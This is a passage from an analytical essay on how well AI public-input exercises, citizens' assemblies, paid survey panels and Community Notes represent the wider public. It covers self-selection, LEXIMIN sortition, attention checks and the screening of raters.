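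About 17 people considered each prompt. If a third of them were American, about 11 people represented the other 18 countries, fewer than one per country. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and it is unlikely that many of the 17 or so people who considered it knew the region first-hand. The full list included a request for relevant Islamic context and another to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but neither appears in the core list.

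In an unusual follow-up, Hitzig and colleagues showed new answers to 685 of the original participants and to 297 newcomers from 31 countries. Both groups preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The criteria therefore predicted the newcomers' choices about as well as the choices of the people who had helped write them. This is only mildly reassuring about the first sample, because the predictions were only modestly better than chance, the newcomers had also volunteered for a study by the same company, and nearly a third of the original participants did not return.

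### Meta's community forums

Meta has used a method closer to a citizens' assembly. In October 2023 it held a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the participants as "scientific samples" of these countries. The forum followed Fishkin's Deliberative Polling method, in which people answer a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, and answer the questionnaire again. According to Ciesla's *Understanding Participation in Deliberative Polling*, the central themes included how human a chatbot should seem and what limits to place on its imitation of human traits.

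In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) announced on Meta's behalf that the company would hold a similar forum in several more countries. Meta held it in October 2024 and lists 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Other developers' exercises had barely reached these countries. The forum averaged 177 participants per country, compared with 386 in 2023. Even with a perfect random sample, this raises the margin of error for each country from about 5 percentage points to about 7.

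Even with scientific sampling, people interested in AI may have been more likely to accept the invitation. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the report on the first forum, covers recruitment as well as participants' attitudes to technology and their use of it. A researcher could check for this bias by comparing those answers with a national survey, and could do the same for opinions using the questionnaire given before the discussion.

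The choice of question can also narrow what people contribute. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that one of the two questions in 2024 was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences for users". Someone who thinks agents shouldn't act unprompted at all would have had to challenge the question before answering it.

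### Experts and advisers

Developers also write rules with the help of people they choose themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude. According to its acknowledgements, Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text, Joe Carlsmith wrote large parts of several sections, and more than 30 other employees gave feedback. Several Claude models commented on drafts and wrote first drafts of some passages. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) also thank 16 outside commenters by name in *Claude's Constitution*, and say they may have missed some people.

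The commenters include the philosopher William MacAskill, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Willison (2026) noticed two Catholic clergymen on the list: a Californian pastor with a master's degree in computer science and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology. Several of the others work on the risks of advanced AI, which is also Anthropic's central concern. That fits the prediction that organisers who invite people will hear views close to their own, but it is weak evidence, because Anthropic does not explain in the acknowledgements how it chose the commenters or what it changed in response to them. A critic of the company could have been among the most influential.

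Anthropic did not present these people as a sample of any group, so it would be unfair to fault them for not resembling the public. The acknowledgements mention no public sample, although three of the employees who gave feedback (Esin Durmus, Deep Ganguli and Alex Tamkin) had worked on the public constitution in 2023. According to Lawfare, the document's significance will depend partly on which outside actors are chosen to shape it.

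Taking part in writing OpenAI's Model Spec depends mainly on working at the company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a group drawn from many departments approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. Outsiders can use feedback forms, publish criticism or take part in an exercise such as the 2025 study, and OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes since the first version. In the 2025 study, however, OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule stood in the Model Spec's order of authority, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users and developers can't override.

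OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI will keep revising it in response to research, real-world use and feedback. That report names no outside advisers, though OpenAI may have consulted some. Without knowing who gave the feedback, nobody can compare them with users, citizens or any other target population.

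### The people who are missing

Even a complete list of participants would not show what the people who were screened out think, and public support for a principle depends partly on their views. Suppose 40% of adults could pass Anthropic's screen and 85% of those people support a principle. Public support is 85% if the people who fail the screen feel the same way, but 70% if only 60% of them support it. The exercise would record the same votes in both cases, although a principle with 70% support would probably have missed the cut-off.

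Breaking the results down by age, income or region could hint at whether people who did not take part would have answered differently, since that is more likely if answers differed widely between groups of participants. Huang and colleagues decided against this to protect participants' privacy and to avoid claiming that a few people spoke for a whole demographic group. Those concerns are reasonable, but the decision removed one of the few clues that the participants' data could provide.

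Organisers could cheaply improve the exercises by asking two or three questions about values before the screening questions. They could then measure how the answers of people who failed the screen differed from those of people who passed, instead of assuming that the difference was small. This would still miss everyone who never joins a survey company's panel or who ignores the invitation. To find out what those people think, organisers would need to run a separate survey and make much more effort to reach them.

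## Citizens' assemblies compared with the public: what a lottery corrects and what it misses

A survey company can recruit only from people who have joined its panel. The organisers of a citizens' assembly usually start from a list that comes much closer to covering the whole population, such as every postal address, and choose at random who gets an invitation.

### The two-stage lottery

Climate Assembly UK met in 2020 to discuss how the country should cut its emissions. In November 2019 the organisers sent 30,000 invitation letters. According to the assembly, 80% went to addresses picked at random nationwide and 20% to addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, estimate that the letters reached about 60,000 eligible people. Of these, 1,715 (2.9%) volunteered.

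In the second stage, a computer randomly picked 110 of the volunteers, using quotas for age, gender, education, ethnicity, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change.

That response rate was fairly normal. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) puts the typical rate at 2% to 5%. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann) gives 3% for Belgium's G1000, 7% for an assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia and 8% for the Dutch Civic Forum. More people dropped out after the draw, and only 70% of those selected turned up in Belgium, 63% in British Columbia and 52% in the Netherlands. Researchers have experimented with invitation letters to see what raises acceptance.

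Because so few people accept, the volunteers can differ greatly from the public. For the 2020 paper, Flanigan and colleagues compared the British volunteers with a general population survey. Highly educated people were especially likely to volunteer, and older, urban, male and non-white people were also more likely to. Among the volunteers, the type of person least likely to accept had an estimated 0.78% chance of doing so. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes volunteers as usually highly self-selected by ideology too.

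Quotas can correct the demographic part of this imbalance. People with higher qualifications were 27% of the UK population and 28% of the assembly's members, regardless of how many of them had volunteered. But quotas also mean that volunteers can't all have the same chance of a seat, because someone from a group with few volunteers needs a higher chance than someone from a group with many.

### How LEXIMIN shares out the seats

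Quotas set how many people of each kind get a seat, but not which volunteers fill those seats. Older software filled the seats one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause a broken quota later. In the 2021 paper, Flanigan and colleagues tested one such program, LEGACY, on the volunteers for ten real assemblies. In nine of them, it gave some people almost no chance of selection. One assembly had 404 volunteers for 40 seats, so the average chance was 9.9%, but the lowest chance for any volunteer was at most 0.11%. The people with very low chances tended to have several traits over-represented among the volunteers.

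Flanigan and colleagues replaced it with LEXIMIN. Among all possible lotteries over groups that meet the quotas, LEXIMIN maximizes the lowest chance that any volunteer has of being selected. It breaks ties by maximizing the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on. In the assembly with 404 volunteers, the lowest chance rose to 4.7%.

There are far too many possible groups to list, so the software starts with a few that meet the quotas and works out the fairest lottery over them. It then adds the group that would improve that lottery most, and repeats until no other group would improve it. One random draw from the finished lottery picks the members. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers turned the result into 1,000 numbered groups and drew a three-digit number live with lottery machines. Volunteers could look up how many of the 1,000 groups they were in.

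In an invented example of how the method treats a scarce category, an assembly on AI has ten seats and 100 volunteers, only five of whom are sceptical about AI. The quotas require six enthusiasts and one to three members from each of the other two categories.

| | Volunteers | Seats allowed | Seats under LEXIMIN | Each volunteer's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 80 | 6 | 6 | 7.5% |
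| Undecided | 15 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 20% |
| Sceptics | 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 20% |

Eighty enthusiasts share six seats, so no lottery can raise the lowest chance of selection above 7.5%. LEXIMIN then maximises the next-lowest chance. The other 20 volunteers share four seats, and each has a 20% chance if those seats go to three undecided people and one sceptic.

That is fair to the volunteers, but perhaps not to the county. If a fifth of residents are sceptics, they should have two seats, which the quota allows. They get only one because the lottery is designed to raise the lowest chances of selection. Few sceptics volunteer, so each already has a good chance, and seats move to categories with more volunteers. An organiser who wants two sceptics has to require exactly two. Each sceptic's chance then rises to 40%, and each undecided volunteer's falls to 13%. Real quotas are often much tighter than in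 this example, which limits the effect.

LEXIMIN also builds its lottery from relatively few possible groups, so one volunteer's chance of being picked can depend strongly on whether another is picked. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every group that meets the quotas the same chance. This is equivalent to drawing whole groups from a hat until one meets all the quotas. Individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, but more varied groups can be drawn. When de Azevedo and Gölz left out one set of quotas, such as those for age, their method was more likely than LEXIMIN to satisfy them anyway. This is useful for representing opinions, since organisers can't set a quota for every view that might matter.

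### People who never volunteer

None of these methods can recover the views of people who ignored the invitation. The quotas may well give Marta, the night-shift care worker, a better chance than most volunteers of being selected for her county's assembly, but only if she volunteers. If she throws the letter away because she can't spare three weekends, the seat will go to someone of the same age and education who has the time.

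About 5.1% of the public were "not at all concerned" about climate change, but Flanigan and colleagues found only four such people among Climate Assembly UK's 1,715 volunteers. If the invitation letters reached a typical mix of people, roughly 3,060 recipients held this view and 0.13% of them volunteered, compared with 2.9% of all recipients.

Three people who were "not at all" concerned got seats, about half the 6.5 that the researchers estimated proportional representation would have given them. The organisers made up for this by slightly over-representing the wider group who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned, who were 17% of members and 14% of the public. The assembly therefore had enough mild sceptics but too few strong ones. At the same rate of volunteering, the letters would have had to reach about 97,500 people to fill the 6.5 seats, even if every unconcerned volunteer got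 one.

The 2020 paper proposes a more ambitious correction, in which the lottery gives each volunteer a chance of selection roughly proportional to 1/q, where q is the chance of taking part from the earlier formula. A person with a 1% chance of volunteering is a quarter as likely to be in the draw as a person with a 4% chance, but about four times as likely to win a seat once there. Everyone in the population then has about the same chance of joining the assembly, and the covariance that causes the error disappears.

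Nobody knows q, a person's chance of accepting an invitation, so Flanigan and colleagues estimated it from traits such as education, age and region. Two people with the same traits therefore get the same estimate, even if one is fascinated by the subject and the other is bored. The researchers left climate concern out of their main analysis because so few volunteers were unconcerned. Weighting also cannot bring in people who would never accept an invitation.

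### Quotas for opinions

Few organisers check how closely members' opinions match the public's. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* says that most citizens' assemblies, including those in Ireland and France, collect no data on attitudes at the start.

Luxembourg's climate assembly of 2022, which had 60 members and 40 substitutes, is an exception. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Enough?*, compare its participants with the population:

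| | Participants | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Have only Luxembourg citizenship | 53% | 53% |
| Have a master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Find politics very interesting | 43% | 24% |
| Are satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Put the environment before jobs and the economy | 77% | 49% at most |

The participants matched the public exactly on citizenship, but differed from it by at least 28 points on the question closest to the assembly's subject. The gap is much too large for the small number of participants to explain.

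Sweden's first two national assemblies give some idea of whether quotas for opinions would have helped. The first, a panel on food convened by the Swedish Food Agency, had quotas only for geography and demographics. The second, on climate, paid its members more and added quotas for how worried people were about the climate and which of eight parties they intended to vote for. Mehr Demokratie's *'Come to an agreement!'* reports that the climate assembly's organisers invited 7,000 residents, 490 expressed interest, and an algorithm selected 60 of them.

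In *Who's in the Room?*, Daw compared members' pre-deliberation answers with national survey results. Members of the food panel differed significantly from the public on 9 of 16 questions, and were more concerned about the climate and more favourable to government intervention. Members of the climate assembly differed on only 3 of 26, close to the one or so that chance alone would produce in a perfectly matched group. But the assembly had only 60 members, so the comparison could easily miss a gap of ten points.

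Self-selection plausibly explains the three remaining differences. Members of the climate assembly were more supportive of involving citizens in climate policy, felt more able to make a difference, and were more likely to expect new jobs from the green transition. People who think citizens should be involved are presumably more likely to accept an invitation to take part.

Much of the improvement probably came from the quotas, since matching people on climate worry should also bring them closer to the public on related questions. The higher pay may also have helped. Daw's comparison can't separate the two effects, and the assemblies also covered different subjects and used different questions.

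Neither Swedish assembly included the strongest sceptics of climate policy. Self-selection and the assemblies' small size are both likely causes. A view held by one Swede in 100 would be missing from more than half of random groups of 60. Organisers who want such a view represented have to reserve a seat for it and find someone willing to fill it.

### Separating who came from what they learned

In *The Good Council*, Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) used an Austrian assembly to separate self-selection from the effect of taking part. The heiress and activist Marlene Engelhorn set up the assembly in 2024 so that 50 residents could discuss wealth inequality and decide how to give away €25 million of her money. The organisers invited 10,000 people at random and offered €1,200 per weekend, childcare and interpreters. About 1,400 people (14%) volunteered, several times the usual rate.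 The organisers then used the LEXIMIN algorithm to draw the members, who closely matched the Austrian population on 35 social and attitudinal categories.

Disslbacher and colleagues surveyed assembly members, unselected volunteers, and a sample of the public. The gap between the unselected volunteers and the public measures self-selection. Because a lottery decided which volunteers became members, the gap between those two groups measures the effect of taking part. All the scores below run from 0 to 1, and the researchers adjusted the gaps for traits such as age, income and education.

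| | Volunteers compared with the public | Members compared with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for taxes on wealth and inheritance | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| Political activity | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Knowing how much wealth the richest 1% own | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Backing the tax design most popular in their own group | +0.11 | +0.41 |

Volunteers were already more favourable to these taxes than the public, and six weekends of discussion did not measurably change this. Before adjustment, the unselected volunteers averaged 0.93 and the public 0.76. The adjustment removed only about a third of this gap, which suggests that demographic quotas would leave most of it in place.

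Taking part had a large effect on members' knowledge and their agreement about details. After the assembly, 87% of members favoured a wealth tax that exempted the first €1 million. Members had discussed that threshold repeatedly, and it was on the assembly's website from early on, so the way the organisers presented the subject may have contributed to this agreement. Someone who saw only the final vote could easily mistake it for a consensus among Austrians.

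The result for political activity is harder to interpret. Members were less active than other volunteers and about as active as the public. An earlier survey suggests that members were already less active than other volunteers before the first meeting, so the draw may, by chance, have corrected the volunteers' bias toward politically active people.

The size of the self-selection effect is uncertain for several reasons. The main comparison used answers given after the assembly. Only 305 of the 1,374 unselected volunteers agreed to be studied, and they may have been the keenest. The sample of the public was not random. The invitation came from an activist who wanted more action on inequality, so it may have attracted more sympathisers than a government letter would have. An AI company that invites people to an assembly could have a similar problem if people who dislike the company ignore its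 letter.

Europolis, a Deliberative Poll held just before the 2009 European Parliament elections, is a more encouraging case, though its data can be read in two ways. It brought together 348 people from 27 countries to discuss immigration and climate change. Researchers had interviewed them at home beforehand, along with many people who did not attend. Fishkin, Luskin and Siu say in *Europolis and the European Wide Public Sphere* that those who attended and those who did not were very similar in age, class and other demographics, and that the "modest differences" were unlikely to affect the results.

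However, the table in the same paper shows that working-class people were 24% of participants and 38% of non-participants. Among participants, 82% were leaning towards voting, compared with 65% of non-participants. Participants had also stayed in education almost two years longer. All three differences are statistically significant.

Fishkin and colleagues have a good case on opinions, though. Participants and non-participants had almost the same average position on a left–right scale and nearly identical views on climate change, although participants were slightly more liberal on immigration. If working-class people differ from everyone else by 20 points on a question, a 14-point shortage of them causes an error of about 3 points. Deliberation moved opinion much further, raising the share of participants who wanted to do everything possible about climate change, even at the economy's expense,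 from 49% to 61%.

The same group could still be a poor guide to public opinion on another subject, such as whether companies should replace call-centre staff with AI, where class might matter much more. The comparison also leaves out everyone who refused the first interview, so it measures only the self-selection that came after it.

### Assemblies on AI

Nobody seems to have published a comparison like the Swedish or Austrian ones for an assembly on AI. Snohomish County's assembly would be difficult to compare well because even a perfect random sample of 40 residents has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a survey could detect only very large differences between members and the county. A group that makes up 5% of residents would have two seats, and losing one member would halve its representation. Meta's 2023 forum averaged 386 people per country, enough to include about 19 from such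 a group.

Organisers of an AI assembly who wanted to copy the Swedish quotas would have to choose between measures such as worry about AI, use of AI and trust in AI companies. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still worry about what it will do to their job, so a quota for worry alone might leave an assembly full of enthusiastic users. The organisers would also need a good survey of the public to set the quotas.

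People with no interest in AI may be the hardest to recruit. Suppose they make up 10% of a county and 0.5% of them would volunteer. A 40-person assembly would need four of them to match their share of the county. To get four volunteers, the organizers would have to invite at least 8,000 people, and all four would have to be chosen. Developers who wanted to select raters by lottery and train a model on the raters' choices would face the same shortage.

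Some people now want to use assemblies for much larger decisions about AI. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the most advanced AI should develop more slowly. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that companies and governments won't slow down unless they trust their rivals to do the same. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. They would all prefer the stag, and settle for a hare only if they expect someone else to leave.

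Landemore and Tang conclude that the rivals need a way to check on one another and a witness they all believe. Inspectors brought in by AI companies to judge them against limits the companies set themselves would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Recruiting a global assembly would be much harder than recruiting a national one. No address list covers the whole world. If seats followed population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members each from China and India and four from the United States. Four people can't reflect the range of American opinion on AI, whatever the quotas. A government could also stop invitations from reaching its citizens or put pressure on those who accepted, which would give it some influence over who takes part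 in an assembly meant to be independent of it.

For Landemore and Tang's purpose, a close match with world opinion may matter less than confidence that nobody hand-picked the members. A public draw like Michigan's would help build that confidence, as long as people also trusted the list of volunteers.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wants both global deliberation and local assemblies to feed into international AI governance. In September 2026 it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. The toolkit would make assemblies cheaper and more common, but interested people would then choose to organise them as well as attend. Unless people are invited at random, a local assembly could draw much the same participants as an open meeting.

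### Does the public mind an unrepresentative assembly?

An assembly's composition may also affect whether people outside it accept its conclusions. Germann tested this with 1,308 people in Ireland, where government-sponsored assemblies are well known. Each read about an imaginary decision on a universal basic income in which parliament went against the reader's preference. Some read that parliament had acted alone, and others that an assembly had first recommended the same decision. This assembly either mirrored the public, over-represented graduates, or over-represented people who disagreed with the reader.

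A representative assembly raised the perceived fairness of the decision by 0.17 on the study's scale, or about 60% of a standard deviation. The gain fell to 0.08 when the other side was overrepresented by 5 points, and disappeared at 20 points. Having too many graduates in the assembly also reduced the gain, even among readers who were graduates.

In Luxembourg, Paulis and colleagues got a weaker result using the real assembly. They told people one of six true facts about its composition, such as its excess of members with pro-climate views, and then asked how likely they were to accept recommendations from an assembly like it. None of the facts made a significant difference on average.

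Some facts did matter to particular groups. People who had supported the assembly became less willing to accept its recommendations if they learned that it had too few members with less education, too many who were pro-climate, or too many who were satisfied with the government. Those who had been sceptical or neutral became more willing, by half a point on a ten-point scale, when they learned that the balance of citizens and foreigners was right. These four effects came from twelve comparisons (six facts for each of two groups), so one could be a fluke, though probably not all four.

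Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap in their results. Germann's readers had just lost a decision, and some learned that the assembly had been tilted towards their opponents. The people in Luxembourg did not yet know what their assembly would recommend, so they had less reason to care who was in it. An assembly on AI would probably face the harsher conditions of Germann's experiment if it recommended something unpopular and a newspaper then reported who its members were.

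People want to see members who differ from them as well as members like themselves. *How minipublics can help democracy*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, reports that survey respondents thought it important to include men and women, young and old, and working-class and middle-class people, although older respondents cared more than younger ones about including older people.

People can doubt that an assembly is representative and still support its proposals. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* describes a survey about the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in which 74% of those who had heard of the convention doubted that its members were representative, yet more than 65% of all respondents supported each of the measures it had proposed for a referendum. Support for an assembly's proposals is therefore not evidence that the public trusts the way its members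 were chosen.

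## Paid online panels and reputation thresholds: who remains after screening

Most AI public-input exercises recruit from an online panel, a company's standing list of people who answer surveys or rate content for pay, and few use a lottery. Huang and colleagues recruited through PureSpectrum. The participants in PRISM, a data set of people's conversations with chatbots, came from Prolific, a British company. People must first join the panel, and then they usually have to maintain a good work record and pass checks within each survey.

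### How panel members differ from the public on AI

In late 2024 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked two samples of US adults the same questions about AI. It recruited 1,510 people from Prolific, using the company's "Representative Sample" option, and 1,099 from Ipsos and other survey firms. The second sample also matched the census closely on education and income. Both had about the right mix of ages and sexes, but they differed in other ways:

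| | Prolific | National sample |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least a bachelor's degree | 51% | 39% |
| Did not finish high school | 0.7% | 10% |
| Average politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 |
| Have had a conversation with an AI or robot | 64% | 29% |
| Have talked about AI or robots with friends or family | 59% | 34% |
| Work with AI | 31% | 19% |
| Would ban the development of sentient AI | 57% | 66% |

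After census weighting, the Prolific and national samples still gave significantly different answers to 82% of the questions. People on Prolific saw less risk from AI and felt less moral concern for it. Demographic traits and experience of AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. For perceived risk, they predicted a gap in the opposite direction, so weighting a Prolific sample by them could move it further from the national one. A quota for AI use might not help either. Differences in how often people read or watched material about AI accounted for part of the gap in perceived risk, but differences in direct experience of AI predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

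The national sample also came from online panels, so both samples leave out people who never join one. The comparison therefore measures how much Prolific participants differ from a better-balanced panel, and they could differ more from the public.

Anthropic's familiarity screen required a recent conversation about AI with friends or family. More than a year later, only 34% of the survey's national sample reported ever having had such a conversation. The questions were worded differently, but probably well under half the public could have passed the screen in 2023.

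OpenAI's grant teams noticed that people recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, and these results partly agree. Both findings suggest that a panel will be too permissive when asked about a rule on what a model may do. But the people on Prolific, who had more experience of AI, cared less about how people treat it, and fewer of them believed that sentient AI already exists (11%, compared with 17%). If a developer asked whether a chatbot should be able to leave an abusive conversation for its own sake, a panel might well support the idea less than the public would.

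### Approval rates and attention checks

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whoever posts a task approves or rejects each piece of work. Researchers have commonly admitted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. A worker with exactly 100 tasks is excluded if six were rejected, and a newcomer can't take part at all. The approval rate is meant to measure care, but it also measures conformity if the people posting tasks reject answers for differing from the majority's.

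These minimums no longer keep out bad data, according to Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022). By then CloudResearch, a company that vets workers on the site, had assessed about 165,000 of them and blocked about 65,000, or 39%. It uses data from researchers, its own tests and technical signals to judge whether workers pay attention and can answer survey questions accurately. Blocking that many people could remove a lot of bad data, but it could also remove people who read English slowly, and a measure of data quality won't show whether their opinions differed.

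An attention check is usually an instruction hidden in a question, such as to ignore the wording and tick a particular box. Failure rates vary widely. In *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion*, one check removed 1,649 of the 3,465 people who entered a survey on the Dynata panel. In *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors*, three checks together removed 20 of 387 people from Prolific. Failure rates depend on the design of the check as well as the panel. Morning Consult's *Using effective attention checks in surveys* describes a check that more than half of respondents failed, many of them by picking only one of the two items they were told to pick.

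If the sincere answers of the people removed differ from everyone else's by ten points, the earlier formula for an excluded group gives an error of nearly five points when screening removes 48% of people and half a point when it removes 5%.

Researchers disagree about how much people who fail attention checks differ from those who pass. Berinsky and colleagues found in 2014 that young, Black, male and less educated respondents were more likely to fail. When Juan and Revilla repeated a survey on climate change in 2021, nearly 58% failed a check, and those people differed from the main sample in education and on five attitudes. However, *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, which tested people on a short text they had just read, found that failure was only modestly linked to age and race, and not consistently linked to politics. I expect screening to bias results most when the checks are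 hard and the subject divides people by education, as AI seems to.

Organisers screen respondents because some answer without reading. Pew Research Center counted respondents as "bogus" if they claimed to live abroad, gave several nonsensical answers, took the survey repeatedly or approved of everything. They made up 7% of respondents in a crowdsourced poll, 5% in polls from panels that anyone could join, and 1% in polls from panels recruited by postal address. People who approve of everything are a particular problem for exercises that ask whether participants agree with a principle. If true support is 52% and 5% of participants agree with every statement, measured support rises to 54.4%. But most of Pew's bogus respondents passed the usual checks for attention and speed, so these checks can exclude honest people and still let many dishonest ones through.

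### Choosing raters who agree with the researchers

In a qualification test, people do sample work before they get the real job. This is simple enough for transcription, where the tester knows the right answer, but harder to justify when the job is to say which of two answers is better.

In 2022 OpenAI described how it hired about 40 contractors to produce training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, including political text, and ranked answers from language models. OpenAI's researchers did the same tasks and measured how often each applicant agreed with them, with a rough pass mark of 75%. They also scored the replies applicants wrote to sensitive prompts and asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

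A hypothetical test with 20 comparisons shows how this favours applicants who share the researchers' outlook. On 14 of the comparisons, careful applicants of every outlook match the researchers' answers 90% of the time. The other six are contested, and careful applicants who share the researchers' outlook match their answers 80% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the opposite outlook.

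| | Passes the full test (15 of 20) | Passes on the 14 uncontested items (11 of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the researchers' outlook | 96% | 96% |
| Careful, opposite outlook | 32% | 96% |
| Guesses every answer | 2% | 3% |

If applicants are evenly split between the two outlooks, three quarters of the careful people who pass the full test share the researchers' outlook. The six contested items barely help catch guessers, so a developer who dropped them would keep nearly all the protection against careless work without skewing the group toward that outlook.

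OpenAI's own results suggest that the effect on InstructGPT was smaller than this. The company also recruited labellers who had not taken the screening test, and they preferred the new model's answers about as often as the screened labellers did. The unscreened labellers agreed with one another slightly more often (77%, compared with 73%), so screening had not produced an unusually uniform group. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and most prompts were ordinary requests on which a labeller's outlook would matter little.

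Much less is public about how the large developers screen raters now, and OpenAI's 2025 study did not name all of its criteria. Outsiders would learn more from a pass rate and a few sample questions from the test than from the number of raters.

### Earning the right to write on Community Notes

Community Notes, in which users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, is the best-documented public system with a reputation threshold. X publishes its algorithm, ratings and enrolment data, while Meta and TikTok do not publish the same for their versions, as *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) points out. Community Notes is only an analogy here, because contributors judge whether a note is helpful, often on a matter of fact, and not how an AI system should behave.

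Contributors to X's Community Notes need a verified phone number, six months on the platform and no recent rule violations. At first they can only rate other people's notes. Twitter, as X was then called, announced in 2022 that newcomers start with a Rating Impact score of zero and can write notes once it reaches five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Anthropic's 30-vote rule also made people vote before writing, but how they voted didn't affect whether they could write.

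The software that decides a note's status works from a formula for each rating:

predicted rating = m + h + i + f × g

Here m is the average rating, h is how generous the rater tends to be, and i is how helpful raters in general find the note. f and g are the positions of the rater and the note on the main line of disagreement between contributors. When a rater likes a note from their own side, f × g accounts for most of that support and i hardly changes. X shows a note publicly if i reaches about 0.4, which normally requires approval from both sides. So the threshold rewards people for anticipating what both sides will accept, which disadvantages minorities less than rewarding agreement with a simple majority.

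Most Community Notes contributors never write a note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 227,702 people had written one by January 2025. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that 930,000 had written or rated one by the previous month, so about a quarter of contributors had written. The share who reached the score of five required to write could be higher or lower, because some who qualify never write and the earliest writers didn't need the score. In a typical recent month, about 40,000 people wrote notes and 605,000 took part in some way. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all the notes that became public.

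The Community Notes data contain no demographics, according to DDIA's *A deep dive into X's Community Notes*, so nobody outside X can compare note writers with the public on age, education or income. Researchers can only infer politics from behaviour. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) scored raters by whether they tended to back corrections of Democrats or of Republicans. Raters as a whole leaned very slightly Democratic, but the most active tenth were more polarised and leaned Republican. A fifth of raters supplied about 80% of ratings. When Nudo and colleagues reran the algorithm without the ten most active people, 4,587 of 152,565 public notes lost that status.

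This measure of politics is rough, since someone who sees more false posts from one party will look partisan. The study is also about how active contributors were, not who crossed the threshold. Still, a score earned by rating favours people who rate a lot, and on Community Notes those people differ from other contributors.

The threshold may also change how people rate. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang et al., 2026) compares ratings before and after October 2022, just after the platform introduced the threshold. The share of raters on the smaller side of the main disagreement fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between a rater's ratings and their alignment with the note (f × g) fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the smaller side also shifted away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage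 points relative to everyone else.

One would expect these changes if people had started rating to protect their scores. But Elon Musk bought the platform that same month and opened the programme to many more people. The influx of newcomers doesn't fully explain the changes, because long-standing contributors shifted more than newcomers did. It's odd that they changed most, though, since the rule at first applied only to new contributors and the platform extended it to everyone later. Long-standing contributors may have expected the extension, or something else about the platform may have changed their behaviour.

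The platform gave a good reason for extending the rule, saying in a statement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* that the requirement had considerably raised the average quality of notes. But the platform presumably relied on contributors' ratings to measure quality, and those would also have risen if people had begun to write what they expected others to approve.

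Community Notes is now a source of public input to AI as well as an analogy for it. SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, trains a version of its Grok model on the program's data to write notes (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The people who keep rating therefore help to shape what the model is trained to treat as worth saying.

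### AI agents that pass as careful people

Reputation thresholds can apply to software as well as people. X requires AI accounts to submit 50 trial notes before they can publish. Other software checks these notes for working links and abuse, and a model trained on contributors' ratings estimates whether people would find them helpful. Miller and colleagues report that 52 of the 65 accounts that began the process submitted enough notes. Of those 52, 47 (90%) passed and five failed the helpfulness check. Fifteen of the accounts that passed never published.

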